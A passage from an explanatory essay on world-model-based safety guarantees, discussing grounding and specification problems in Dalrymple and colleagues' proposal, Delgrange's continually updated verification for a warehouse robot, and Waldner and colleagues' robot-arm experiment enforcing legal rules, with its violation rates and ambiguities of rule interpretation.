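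They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan. They point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

The argument from dangerous AI does not show that a model would have the variables this approach needs. A model could be accurate enough for a dangerous plan and still have no variable that matches "harm" or "intact", which is the pointers problem again. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest that the model allow a range of behaviours and that the verifier check all of them. This makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the model allows a worker to step in front of the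 robot at any moment, the verifier may be unable to approve any plan that moves the crate.

"Harm" is also vague, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

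### Proofs for a model that keeps learning

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes updating the guarantee as the model learns. His example is a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package and always avoid collisions. Software would turn this specification into a reward function. While learning to earn the reward, the robot would also learn a simplified world model for a verifier to analyse.

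The system would continually estimate how much this simplified model differs from the real warehouse. Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor, and the model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but none appeared in the training data. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified because the training data includes too little evidence about it.

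This could expose errors in the dynamics and warn engineers when the learned model no longer fits the warehouse. But it doesn't check the grounding, so if the robot's software counts a package on the ramp as delivered, the model could predict that reading perfectly and the verifier would find no error.

Another part of the proposal could change the goal itself. If something blocks a corridor, for example, a language model revises the specification and writes a new program to serve as the world model. The verifier then checks the program against the revised specification, but that check can't show whether the operator would accept the revision. Delgrange acknowledges that drift in the specification or in the simplified model can amplify errors. His paper sets out a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested the complete system.

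### A robot arm that follows legal rules

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that combines a learned world model with written rules but has no formal guarantee. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide. The centre cell is off limits unless the cube first visits a checkpoint, which turns a sign green.

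DINO-WM predicts the result of each push. Probes read the cube's position and the colour of the sign from DINO-WM's vectors, and a logic program applies the rules to these facts. The planner then discards any push that it expects to break a rule. Waldner and colleagues ran each version of the planner 400 times in the main comparison:

| Planner | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | About 11% |
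| Follows the rules | 64.7% |
| Follows the rules with a 4 cm safety margin | 88.7% |
| Follows the rules using the cube's true position | 93% |

The planner's behaviour depended on the rules. When the sign forbade the centre cell, the cube entered it after 7.4% of the decisions where it could have done so, compared with 53.5% when the sign permitted it. In another experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule partway through each run that the cube must return to its starting cell, and it did so in 82% of runs. An operator could therefore usually change the goal while the system was working.

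Most of the violations came from errors in prediction or in the probes. The average error was 3.1 cm, but in the worst 1% of pushes it was at least 19 cm, which is more than the width of a cell. One rule requires the cube to leave the centre cell if it is there illegally. The system applied this rule 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the cell.

Even with perfect perception, "the cube must not be in the centre cell" has several reasonable meanings. It could apply to the cube's centre or to the whole cube, and to its entire path or only to where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each reading. The planner obeyed the rule in 97.8% of runs if only the centre of the resting cube counted, but in 65.5% if the whole cube had to stay out along its entire path. They didn't discover how many readings were possible until they had to enforce the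 rule.

The legal text fixes this system's vocabulary, so an engineer can trace every decision to the rule and facts behind it. DINO-WM's frozen encoder also keeps the coordinates fixed. But the grounding still depends on trained probes, and retraining them could change which positions count as "in the centre cell".

Waldner and colleagues recommend that lawmakers supply each rule with the measurement method they had in mind. A warehouse operator could do the same with a goal by storing at(crate, dock) together with the one-metre limit, the part of the crate to measure from, and a set of labelled photographs. Engineers could then test each new encoder or probe against that record before the robot used it.
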